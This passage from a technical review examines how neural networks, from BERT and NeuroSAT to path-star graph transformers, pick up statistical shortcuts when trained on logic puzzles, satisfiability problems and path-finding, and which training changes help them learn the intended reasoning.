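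Simply discarding puzzles from the original dataset would have distorted its spread of puzzle sizes. Of 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, only 339 would have been left, while nearly all of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules would have been kept. To preserve that spread and the original amount of data, the researchers generated ten times as many puzzles, 5.6 million in all, and selected from those. They balanced only puzzles with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data, because going up to 110 rules would have required more than a hundred times the original data.

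BERT trained on the original data scored 95.5% on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 6 but 88.3% on the rebalanced ones. The rebalanced puzzles were selected from the same generator's output, so the drop is good evidence that the network used the number of rules, or something closely tied to it. Training on the rebalanced data raised accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. When Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 57.2%.

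The error rate at depth 6 fell from 42.7% to 31.9%, so about three quarters of the errors remained. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to other statistical features, such as the branching factor, which is the average number of adjectives per rule when each fact counts as a rule with one adjective. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a higher branching factor should make a query less likely to be provable.

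Removing several features together by resampling soon becomes expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with certain features is provable, and p is above one half, balancing them means keeping all the unprovable ones and an equal number of provable ones. That leaves a fraction 2(1 − p), so the generator has to produce at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as much data:

| Puzzles with | Share provable | Data needed |
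|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are minimums, because each row balances only one combination of values, and other combinations may be more lopsided. On puzzles like those in the last row, a network could be right 99% of the time by looking only at these three numbers.

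It is less clear that the number of rules explains the failure on Label-Priority puzzles in particular. Vompa and Tammet measured how strongly various features correlate with provability in their own versions of the two datasets. On this scale, 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and negative values mean that a higher number goes with unprovable queries:

| Feature | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
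|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Times the query is a condition in a rule | 0.26 | −0.17 |

The number of rules correlates with the answer in the same direction in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would often still guess correctly after the switch. Other features look more damaging, such as the number of rules that conclude the query, which is the best predictor of these five in Rule-Priority but nearly useless in Label-Priority. Zhang and colleagues did not rebalance this feature, so its share of the remaining errors is unknown.

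### Training on written proofs

Enström and colleagues tested whether adding proofs to the training data would keep a network from learning shortcuts. They used BART, a transformer about the same size as BERT that can also generate text.

Training BART to write out a whole proof before the answer did not remove the shortcuts. After training on Rule-Priority puzzles, it scored 75.2% overall on Label-Priority puzzles, below the 84.7% scored by the BERT model that gave only answers. Training on the rebalanced puzzles raised BART's score to 83.2%, which suggests that it was also using the number of rules.

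Accuracy can be misleading. The BART model trained on whole Label-Priority proofs scored 76.5% on Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 6 by answering "false" almost every time. It correctly labelled only 3% of the provable ones.

In a second version, BART output one rule at a time, choosing a rule whose conditions were already satisfied. An ordinary program checked the rule and added its conclusion to the facts. BART then received the updated puzzle and repeated the process until it classified the query as true or false. This system scored above 99.8% overall for every combination of training and test data. Trained on Rule-Priority, it made no errors on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 6.

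BART's most common remaining mistake was to name a rule that the puzzle did not contain, usually a real rule with one or more conditions missing. Sometimes it replaced an adjective with a synonym instead, such as "fearless" with "courageous", because of its earlier training on ordinary English. For the same reason, it stopped in one puzzle after proving "adorable" when the query was "cute". It also occasionally mistook a rule's conclusion for a fact when the conclusion appeared near a fact in the text.

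Enström and colleagues conclude that working step by step makes the network less likely to pick up spurious correlations. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the network's job also became much easier. The program kept track of what had been proved, so the network never had to carry out a chain of deductions. The researchers also point out that splitting the proofs into nearly four million single steps gave the network more training data.

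Later language models also do much better when they can write out their steps. Vompa and Tammet gave both kinds of SimpleLogic puzzle to open models with about 30 billion weights. When the models had to answer directly, they did no better than guessing on Label-Priority puzzles from depth 2 onwards. When they could write out their steps, one model, Qwen 3, stayed above 90% on both kinds.

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) tested models on similar puzzles up to depth 11. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, got every puzzle right, even when strings of random characters replaced the adjectives. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary words and about 65% with random characters. This change would not affect a program that applied the rules, though the strings may also have been harder for the model to read.

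### Paired counterexamples and a step-by-step signal

Vompa and Tammet tried to get a network to answer correctly without writing any steps. They first corrected a problem with how earlier work had measured depth. Counting forwards from the facts or backwards from the query gives the same depth for provable queries, but the two counts can differ widely for unprovable ones. If no rule has the query as its conclusion, a backward search fails at once, even if forward chaining from the facts would run for six rounds.

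In Rule-Priority data balanced by backward depth, most unprovable puzzles still have low forward depth, so forward depth becomes a spurious feature. Vompa and Tammet instead balanced their data by forward depth, with 50,000 puzzles for each combination of depth and answer.

They then edited puzzles instead of discarding them, which avoids resampling. For each puzzle, they made a nearly identical one with the opposite answer. To make a query unprovable, their program removes rules or facts until no proof is left, and usually replaces each removed rule with a decoy that has the same conclusion but conditions that do not hold. To make a query provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. In the combined Rule-Priority data, the correlation between the answer and the number of rules fell from 0.28 to 0.02, and the correlation between the answer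 and the number of rules that conclude the query fell from 0.49 to 0.13.

The other change was to the training signal, with each example containing the puzzle, the answer and a written forward-chaining proof. The network learned to produce both the answer and the proof, but the researchers blocked attention between them, so it had to answer without seeing the proof. In the tests of direct answers, the network wrote no proof and so had no extra computation. Any benefit in these tests must therefore come from the supervision, whereas a benefit from chain of thought could usually come from either the supervision or the extra computation.

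They trained small transformers with eight layers on Rule-Priority puzzles, with every combination of these changes and two changes to the architecture. One let every position in the puzzle attend to every other, including later ones. The other added feedforward blocks, which process each position separately after attention. The table gives the accuracy of direct answers in percent on puzzles of trained size and depth, before and after the researchers added the paired counterexamples:

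| Architecture | Label-Priority, with step-by-step signal | Label-Priority, without signal | Rule-Priority, without signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 66.3 → 77.7 | 56.8 → 58.2 | 87.9 → 55.7 |
| Full attention within the puzzle | 81.0 → 85.7 | 56.8 → 65.6 | 89.2 → 83.3 |
| Feedforward blocks | 64.1 → 71.2 | 56.8 → 54.2 | 87.6 → 53.9 |
| Both | 81.4 → 86.7 | 62.3 → 52.4 | 91.8 → 53.6 |
| Average change | +7.1 | −0.6 | −27.5 |

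With the step-by-step signal, the pairs helped in every case. Without it, their effect on Label-Priority puzzles ranged from a gain of about 9 points to a loss of about 10. The pairs also double the amount of data, so Vompa and Tammet repeated one comparison with equal amounts, using full attention and the signal. The pairs still raised accuracy by an average of 8.2 points over three runs, though the gain varied widely between runs.

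The last column is the most informative about BERT's failure. When the cues were weakened, three of the four networks could no longer solve even puzzles from their own training source, which suggests that the cues were not the only obstacle to learning the intended solution. Vompa and Tammet suggest that these networks had reduced their loss only by using the cues, and had nothing else to learn from once the cues were gone. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the features were much easier, and networks learned the complex feature as soon as the simple one was removed.

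The step-by-step signal made a larger difference than the pairs. It raised accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles by an average of 18.9 points across all the combinations. This suggests that a chain of dependent steps is hard to learn when the training data give only the final answer.

Adding layers also helped, but only with the signal. With the signal, the pairs and full attention, accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles rose from 85.7% with 8 layers to 99.3% with 24 and 100.0% with 128. Without the signal, networks with 16 and 32 layers scored 53.9% and 61.6%, below the 65.6% of the 8-layer network. Even the successful networks did less well beyond their training range. The 128-layer network scored 93.2% on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 7 to 12, and 78.0% when these puzzles could also have up to 60 adjectives.

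The internal states of the successful networks contain traces of forward chaining. Vompa and Tammet could read off which statements in a puzzle were provable, including ones not in the query, and could do so more accurately in deeper networks. But the networks may not follow that algorithm throughout. When every rule had only one condition, an 8-layer network usually reached its answer in fewer layers than the puzzle had steps. It could have done this by joining "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C", which doubles the length of the chain with each layer. With three conditions per rule, it needed about one layer per step. The researchers did not alter these internal states to see whether the answers changed, so the evidence for either method is indirect.

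These results also weaken the argument that a network can't learn to reason from data unless someone first removes countless statistical features. The training data for the 128-layer network still contained such features, including the number of rules that conclude the query, but the network solved practically every Label-Priority puzzle of the sizes and depths it was trained on. Vompa and Tammet trained their networks from scratch and labelled each part of the input as a fact, condition or conclusion, so the same method might not work as well for BERT. Still, spurious features probably explain only part of BERT's failure, and much of the rest probably comes from training on final answers alone.

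## Satisfiability problems that are mostly easy

Forward chaining requires no guessing, because a proved statement stays proved. Many other logic problems do require guessing, and the standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals, which are variables or their negations, with "or", as in "A or not B or C". The problem is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

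Questions about what follows from a set of rules fit this form. The rule "if A and B, then C" is the clause "not A or not B or C". A statement follows from the rules exactly when no assignment satisfies both the rules and the statement's negation.

### Propagation and search

If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. Unit propagation applies this rule over and over until nothing changes. Suppose that Bob is round, round people are big, and big people are not green. To find out whether Bob could be green, we add that as a fourth clause:

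- round
- not round or big
- not big or not green
- green

Propagation makes "round" true, then "big" true, then "green" false, which contradicts the fourth clause. This contradiction shows that Bob is not green, and the solver found it without guessing.

Propagation cannot even start on the next formula, because every clause has two open literals:

- A or B
- A or not B
- not A or B

A solver has to guess a value for one of the variables. If it makes A false, the first clause requires B to be true and the second requires B to be false, so the solver backtracks and makes A true. The third clause then makes B true, and all three clauses hold. With a fourth clause, "not A or not B", this branch would fail too and the formula would be unsatisfiable. Researchers measure how hard a problem is for a solver by counting the solver's guesses (decisions) and the contradictions it runs into (conflicts).

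Fast methods exist for all satisfiability problems with two literals per clause, but no known method is fast on every problem with three literals per clause (3-SAT).

### Where the hard problems are

Most random 3-SAT problems are nevertheless easy. A given assignment makes a random three-literal clause false with probability 1/8, so with n variables and m clauses the average number of satisfying assignments is

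2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

A random 3-SAT formula with 12 variables and 24 clauses has about 166 satisfying assignments on average. With 96 clauses the average is about 0.01, so at most about 1% of such formulas are satisfiable. A program that used only the ratio of clauses to variables would usually be right in both cases. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, find the same pattern in sets of English sentences. For sentences with verbs, the ratios of sentences to nouns and of sentences to verbs both matter.

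In very large random 3-SAT formulas, the chance of satisfiability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at about 4.27 clauses per variable. In small formulas, the drop is more gradual and happens at a higher ratio. *G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023), a benchmark for neural SAT solvers, uses an equation in which the chance reaches one half at a ratio of about 5.5 for 10 variables and 4.4 for 40.

Solvers do the most work near the halfway point. A wrong guess seldom matters when a formula has few clauses, because there are many solutions. With many clauses, it leads to a contradiction almost at once. In between, solutions are rare or absent, and a solver may have to make many more guesses before it detects a wrong one. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran a standard solver on formulas with 75 variables in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, and its median number of decisions peaked near 4.26 clauses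 per variable.

### RuleTaker and its harder version

Clark and colleagues used RuleTaker, a dataset of facts and rules, to argue that transformers can learn to reason. Its rules allow negation, so its language can express any 3-SAT problem. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Kyle Richardson and Ashish Sabharwal ran a standard solver on the dataset to check how often hard problems appear in it. The solver settled the median problem without any search, with no decisions and no conflicts.

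They then generated 3-SAT problems near the halfway point and translated them into RuleTaker's English. T5 scored 97.5% on ordinary RuleTaker problems but 57.7% on the hard ones, and RoBERTa fell from 98.7% to 59.6%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 43% on the ordinary problems and 50% on the hard ones.

The hard problems were small, with five to seven variables and therefore at most 128 possible assignments. But some of the drop may have come from their unfamiliar mix of facts and rules. Ordinary RuleTaker texts usually contain several facts, whereas this generator produced a fact, such as "The lion is red", only when it drew the same variable three times for one clause, which happens at most 4% of the time.

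Richardson and Sabharwal also compared ways of choosing training problems. They trained T5 on ten-variable problems in sentences like "If carrot and not steak then apples", and tested it on problems with five to ten variables. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| Training problems | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the easy extremes | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| At random from a wide range of ratios | 89.7 | 78.7 |
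| Mostly near the halfway point | 92.4 | 86.4 |

Random sampling was barely better than using only the extremes. Training on hard problems helped even on easy ones.

Training did not produce a method that works at every size. A network trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables scored 88.5% on hard problems with 12 variables, 80.7% with 20, 61.4% with 40 and 51.8% with 50, which is close to guessing. It scored only 59.1% on easy problems with 50 variables, although the ratio of clauses to variables is enough to answer nearly all of them correctly. So the network was not using the ratio well at that size either. Text length may be part of the cause, since the larger problems can exceed the 512-token length used in T5's original training.

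### Harder problems or a missing cue?

Training near the halfway point may have helped for two reasons. Problems there need more search, so a network that has learned only the easier subproblem still makes many errors it can learn from. The ratio also stops being a useful spurious feature. Richardson and Sabharwal aimed for a region where 40% to 60% of problems are satisfiable, so a guess based on the ratio is right at most 60% of the time there. They mention both effects, but their comparison cannot separate them.

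An experiment that could do so would need four training sets, with difficulty measured by a solver's decisions and conflicts:

| | Ratio predicts the answer | Ratio does not predict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | Ordinary random problems far from the halfway point | The same ratios, with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems at each |
| Hard problems | Satisfiable problems from slightly below the halfway point, unsatisfiable ones from slightly above | Equal numbers of both at each ratio near the halfway point |

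All four networks would then take the same test of hard problems at a single ratio, half of them satisfiable. If balancing the easy problems produced most of the gain, the ratio was the main obstacle. If training on hard problems produced most of it even when the ratio revealed the answer, difficulty mattered more. The second set would be difficult to build, because unsatisfiable problems are rare at low ratios and planting contradictions in them could create a new cue.

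Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The closest work varies the test problems but not the training problems. In *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025) trained NeuroSAT, a network designed for SAT, at a ratio of about 4.7. They tested it at several fixed ratios, with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems at each. It scored 97.6% at a ratio of 3.5, 95.5% at 4.7 and 99.4% at 6. Within each test, the network could not infer the answer from the ratio, so difficulty itself has some effect, though only a few points here.

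Another way to remove the cue is to ask for a satisfying assignment, which a model cannot work out from the ratio alone. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested language models this way in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, using formulas of up to ten variables. For most of the models, accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. Hazra and colleagues attribute this to a lack of statistical shortcuts. But in both the easy and hard regions, accuracy also rose with the share of assignments that satisfied the formula, as it would if a model simply tried a few assignments. DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of thought, was about equally accurate regardless of this share, and its steps resembled a search with backtracking.

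Zhang, Chen and Chen gave language models unsatisfiable formulas with ratios from 3.5 to 4, where formulas are usually satisfiable. Most models did badly on the larger ones, but probably not because they relied on the ratio, since they also answered "satisfiable" at ratios above 5, where almost no formula of that size is satisfiable. A model that answers "satisfiable" regardless of the formula gets half the answers right on a balanced test, so the researchers used pairs of formulas that differed by one small edit and had opposite answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs with 25 variables right. Models not designed for long reasoning typically got less than 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

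### NeuroSAT

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) also removed the ratio as a cue from the training data. Its generator adds random clauses until the problem becomes unsatisfiable, then makes a copy with one literal of the last clause negated. Because the last clause made the problem unsatisfiable, every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false. Negating any one of them makes that clause true, so the copy is always satisfiable. The two problems have the same numbers of variables and clauses but opposite answers.

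Their graph neural network, NeuroSAT, represents a formula as a graph, with a node for every literal and every clause and a connection wherever a literal occurs in a clause. Each node stores 128 numbers. In every round, the nodes send messages along their connections and update these numbers, using the same weights each time. NeuroSAT can therefore take formulas of any size and run for any number of rounds. At the end, it computes a vote from each literal's node, and the average vote determines its answer.

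NeuroSAT trained on millions of problems with 10 to 40 variables, told only whether each was satisfiable. It classified 85% of new 40-variable problems correctly. Selsam and colleagues could also read a satisfying assignment from its internal numbers for 70% of the satisfiable problems. These assignments are much stronger evidence than accuracy that the network was solving the problems, because anyone can check an assignment and counting clauses would not reveal it.

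Running the network for longer also helped. It solved fewer than 10% of satisfiable problems with 200 variables in the 26 rounds used in training, but 25% in four times as many rounds. It also found solutions to 85% of 4,888 satisfiable problems that encoded questions about small graphs, such as whether the points can be coloured with a few colours so that no two connected points match.

However, NeuroSAT learned only half of the task. It became confident when it found a solution but never became confident that none existed. It still classified 96% of unsatisfiable problems correctly, because it predicted "unsatisfiable" by default and rarely became confident of a solution that did not exist.

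The same architecture learned a shortcut when it was trained on different data. Selsam and colleagues put one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long, in every unsatisfiable problem. The trained network reached 100% accuracy, apparently by recognising those three contradictions. It did not need to search for solutions, and there was no sign that it could prove other problems unsatisfiable.

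The contrast shows how much the training data matter, but it does not settle the question about hard samples. NeuroSAT's generator stops adding clauses as soon as a problem becomes unsatisfiable, so its pairs are also fairly hard. NeuroSAT's success, like the gain in T5's accuracy, could come from the absence of the cue, the difficulty of the problems or both.

### Do graph networks learn to backtrack?

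A modern solver records each conflict as a new clause so that it doesn't repeat the same mistake. Li, Guo and Si added such learned clauses to the test formulas, so that a backtracking solver could finish them in a few steps. When trained on ordinary formulas with 40 to 200 variables, the neural network NeuroSAT classified 84.6% of these expanded formulas correctly, while a version trained on expanded formulas classified 100% correctly. The researchers infer that training on ordinary formulas does not teach the network backtracking search.

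This inference is weaker than it looks, because the first network was not trained on formulas with learned clauses. The perfect score is also suspect. When Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with learned clauses, it scored 99.9% on random 3-SAT problems that included such clauses and 50.0% on ordinary ones. It had probably come to use the added clauses as a cue.

Li, Guo and Si found more direct evidence by decoding the network's current assignment after every round. At first the network changed many variables per round, and the number of violated clauses fell quickly. Later it changed few or none, and sometimes got stuck on an assignment that still violated a clause. This resembles greedy local search, which repeatedly makes changes that reduce the number of violated clauses. Local search can find solutions but cannot prove that none exist, which fits NeuroSAT's behaviour on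 unsatisfiable problems.

### A bottleneck in the graph

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, Skenderi (2025) puts part of the blame on the architecture. A node's 128 numbers have to summarise messages from a neighbourhood that grows rapidly with distance, and much of the information is lost on the way. Researchers call this oversquashing. It is worst at connections that have few short routes around them, which a measure called curvature identifies by negative values. If a literal occurs in a clauses and one of those clauses has b literals, the curvature of the connection between them is at least

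2/a + 2/b − 2,

provided that a and b are both at least 2. In large random formulas, short loops are rare and the true value is close to this. For a three-literal clause, it is −1/3 if the literal occurs in two clauses and −1 if it occurs in six. Skenderi proves that in very large random formulas the curvature approaches 2/b − 2 as the ratio of clauses to variables grows, which is −4/3 for 3-SAT.

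To test the idea, Skenderi changed the connections in the test graphs to make the curvature less negative, without retraining the networks. NeuroSAT then solved 82% of 3-SAT problems, up from 69%, and 69% of problems with four literals per clause, up from 44%. But Skenderi acknowledges that changing connections also changes the formula. Each added connection puts another literal into a clause, which makes the clause easier to satisfy, so the new problems may have had more solutions. Adding connections that carry messages without counting as literals would be a fairer test.

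Skenderi also reports that a curvature-based score has a correlation of 0.98 with NeuroSAT's error rate, compared with 0.32 for the ratio. The comparison uses four datasets, one of which has by far the highest score and error. Among the other three, the dataset with the lowest score has the highest error.

Fu and colleagues' results also count against a purely geometric explanation. Curvature becomes steadily more negative as the ratio rises, but their NeuroSAT did best at the highest ratio. Those formulas had at most 40 variables, and the network only had to classify them. A bottleneck could still matter for larger formulas or for finding assignments.

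## Path-finding where most of the answer is trivial to predict

Most problems in satisfiability datasets are easy. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, all the problems are about equally hard, but most of each answer is easy to predict.

The task uses path-star graphs, in which several arms of equal length extend from a start node and never meet. Each node has a random number as its name. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start node and a target node at the end of one arm. It must write out that arm from start to target.

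### One small graph, node by node

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms of four nodes, counting the start node. The start is 4, the target is 7, and the connections are:

5→10, 2→7, 4→9, 1→3, 8→2, 4→5, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1

The easiest method is to work backwards from the target. Only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and only 4 leads to 8, so the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Working forwards takes longer because three connections leave the start, and you can't tell that you chose the wrong one until you reach the end of its arm.

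Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. For each token of a training answer, the network receives the question and all the correct earlier tokens, and has to predict the next one. It sees the correct beginning even if it would have written something else. After training, it has to continue from its own output instead. In the example, teacher forcing sets the network four separate tasks:

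| Node to predict | Part of the answer it sees | Simplest method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Copy the start node from the question |
| 8 | 4 | Trace the arm back from 7, since three connections leave 4 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | Look up the only connection that leaves 8 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Look up the only connection that leaves 2, or copy the target |

Only the first node after the start, the 8, requires finding the arm. If there are d arms and the network guesses among the d possible first nodes, its loss is log d for that node and close to zero for the others. Its chance of writing the whole arm correctly is 1/d.

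The look-up rule solves an easier subproblem. Unlike a spurious feature, it is always right when the previous node is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat because the correct beginning of the answer helps the network, just as the questioner's posture helped the horse.

### Guessing the arm

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of each shape. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. GPT-2 large has 36 layers and had already learned from ordinary text. The third was Mamba, which is not a transformer. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were entirely correct:

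| Network | Training | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Guessing the arm) | | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-Mini | Ordinary | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| | Reversed answers | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| | Without the teacher | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 large | Ordinary | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
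| | Reversed answers | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| | Without the teacher | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Mamba | Ordinary | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| | Reversed answers | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| | Without the teacher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, all three networks did no better than guessing the arm. They failed even on graphs from the same source as their training data, whereas BERT failed on logic puzzles only when the puzzles came from a different generator.

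To check that the networks relied on the look-up rule, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node, a test similar to the one in which Pfungst misled Hans. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed the arm containing that node to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

This result is also evidence against a common explanation that next-token prediction fails because small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens contains an error 87% of the time. But GPT-Mini's errors came at the first node. When it received the correct first node, it almost always completed the arm, even when the arm had 40 nodes.

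### Reversing the answer and removing the teacher

In one control, the networks had to write the arm from the target back to the start. Each node can then be found by looking up the previous one, so the first node is no longer hard to predict. Accuracy rose to at least 96%, except for the two smaller networks on graphs with 20 arms.

The other control replaced the correct beginning of the answer with identical placeholders during training, so the network had to predict every node from the question alone. This made the look-up rule useless, but it also made training much harder, and in most cases the networks could not fit even the training data. GPT-2 large did learn four of the six graph shapes, including one with two arms of ten nodes, on which it scored 98.8%.

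On graphs with five arms, GPT-2 large first learned the nodes nearest the target, as expected if it was working backwards. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a similar backward mechanism in a simplified transformer trained to predict two tokens at a time. The paper also reports the same attention patterns in an ordinary 8-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes each.

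The network's success when trained without the teacher is strong evidence that it is expressive enough to solve the task. In GPT-2, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the later placeholders could not help with the first node. The network therefore had no more computation for that choice than it has with ordinary training.

### Proofs that transformers can express the solution

Frydenlund also proved, by writing programs in RASP, that transformers can express the solution. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so if a RASP program solves a task, some choice of transformer weights does too.

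One program joins connections into links that double in length each round, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length. An arm with 16 connections takes about four rounds instead of 16. One of the networks trained on logic puzzles may have combined its rules in the same way.

This program only works if every position can attend to every other, which GPT-style networks do not allow. For those networks, Frydenlund's program needs layers in proportion to the arm's length. It also needs two rules, because the next connection in an arm may come before or after the current one in the shuffled list. Neither program needs more layers when there are more arms. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect a network of reasonable depth to fail on two arms of five nodes.

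### The first node on its own

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 large on the first node alone, and its accuracy was still close to chance, at 50.2% with two arms and 18.9% with five. This suggests that the look-up rule does more than distract the network, because removing the distraction should have helped. They conclude that the first node is hard to learn by itself and that the network needs the later nodes as a guide. The later nodes stop providing that guidance once the network can predict them with the look-up rule.

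The theoretical argument treats learning as a search for the right combination of steps. If the solution takes l steps and the network could use any operation from a set C at each step, there are |C|^l combinations, or 10,000 for four steps and ten operations. If a single wrong step makes the first node wrong, a combination with three correct steps scores no better than one with none. Training then gets no signal from partial progress and has to try a number of combinations that grows exponentially with l.

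In the XOR problem, once the network learned the cue, the errors from which it could have learned the true rule shrank. In path-finding, the error on the first node stays large, but according to this argument, small improvements in the method do not reduce it.

The argument does not quite fit path-star graphs, because every step of the solution repeats the same operation of finding the node that leads to the current one. A network biased toward repeating one operation would need to search only |C| possibilities. Because of this exception, which Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge, their theorem does not prove that the path-star task itself is hard to learn.

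### Learning the task with the shortcut still available

Frydenlund found that overfitting was part of the problem. With 100 possible node names, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose a target and a graph with two arms of five nodes. A network trained on two million of these combinations almost never sees the same graph with two different targets, so it can memorise accidental links between node names and answers. Showing each graph with more than one target reduced the overfitting. A transformer with attention in both directions then learned the task in nearly every run, but GPT-style networks still failed.

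Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, removed this obstacle by generating new graphs throughout training. Frydenlund also used only as many names as there were nodes and put the question before the graph. Even so, with ordinary training, an 8-layer GPT-style network failed in all 40 runs on graphs with two to five arms of five or seven nodes.

Several changes then made the task learnable:

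- **Masking** hides or replaces parts of the correct beginning during training.
- **Nearer targets** can be any node on the arm after the start, not just the last.
- **Mixed lengths** means that the training graphs have arms of different lengths.
- **Branching arms** turn each arm into a tree. The network has to write the side branches before the branch with the target, so each fork poses a smaller version of the original choice.
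- **Ranking** trains the network to put all the remaining nodes of the arm in order, as well as predicting the next one.

All of these except ranking use ordinary next-token prediction with teacher forcing. The table gives the number of runs out of five that reached at least 95% accuracy:

| Training | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 5 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 7 | 5 arms of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
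| Masking | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Nearer targets | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Mixed lengths | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Branching arms | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ranking | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The networks trained on mixed lengths were also tested on mixed lengths, up to the length shown. Those trained on branching arms were tested on ordinary path-star graphs, which had made up only 10% of their training data.

Frydenlund argues that these changes all give the network intermediate steps to learn from. In the small example, finding the 8 requires tracing back one connection from a target of 2 and two from a target of 7. A network that has learned the one-step case has part of the method for the two-step case. If the target is always at the end of an arm of fixed length, the network never trains on the one-step case.

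Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues obtained a similar result in *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) by inserting later nodes of the path just after the start node in some training answers. In the small example, the answer might become 4, [2], 8, 2, 7. The network then has to trace back from 7 to 2, and then from 2 to 8. With ordinary teacher forcing, the insertions raised accuracy from 5% to 100% on graphs with 20 arms of five nodes, even when the network wrote its test answers without the inserted nodes.

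The order in which the graph's connections are listed also affects how hard the task is to learn. When Frydenlund kept each arm's connections in order but mixed the arms together, ordinary training succeeded in every run with two to four arms of five nodes. The next connection in an arm then always comes later in the list, so a GPT-style network needs only one rule for following an arm. Some of the original difficulty therefore came from combining one-way attention with a shuffled list.

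### Where the two accounts differ

In both accounts, the first node is hard to learn alone, and the look-up rule uses up the training signal from the other nodes. But they imply different remedies. If the shortcut itself is the obstacle, training has to withhold the correct beginning of the answer, or change the answer so that look-up is enough. If the obstacle is a lack of intermediate steps, the network can keep the shortcut as long as training also includes shorter versions of the problem.

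Masking does not distinguish the two accounts, because it both removes the shortcut and trains an intermediate step. When the 8 is hidden, the network can no longer look up the 2 from it and may have to trace back from 7, which is also the first step towards finding the 8. Training on the first node alone does not distinguish them either, since it removes both the shortcut and the intermediate steps.

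Nearer targets and mixed lengths are better tests of whether the shortcut must be blocked, because they leave the correct beginning visible and the look-up rule intact. Bachmann and Nagarajan's account does not clearly explain why these changes should help, but both worked on small graphs. With nearer targets, 16 of 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes. These results are good evidence that blocking the shortcut is unnecessary.

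Under conditions close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, with a fixed dataset, 100 names and the question after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs with nearer targets succeeded. Frydenlund suggests that this explains why another group found no benefit from the same change.

The two accounts are still closer than they may seem. Bachmann and Nagarajan's search argument concerns problems that all need the same number of steps. They also point out that a network can easily learn the first node when arms have only three nodes, because that node then comes just before the target. Adding shorter arms to the training data uses this exception.

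There is a larger disagreement about what the failure implies for language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that next-token prediction is poorly suited to tasks that require planning, such as writing a story whose twist must be planned from the start. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure on path-star graphs to the next-token objective.

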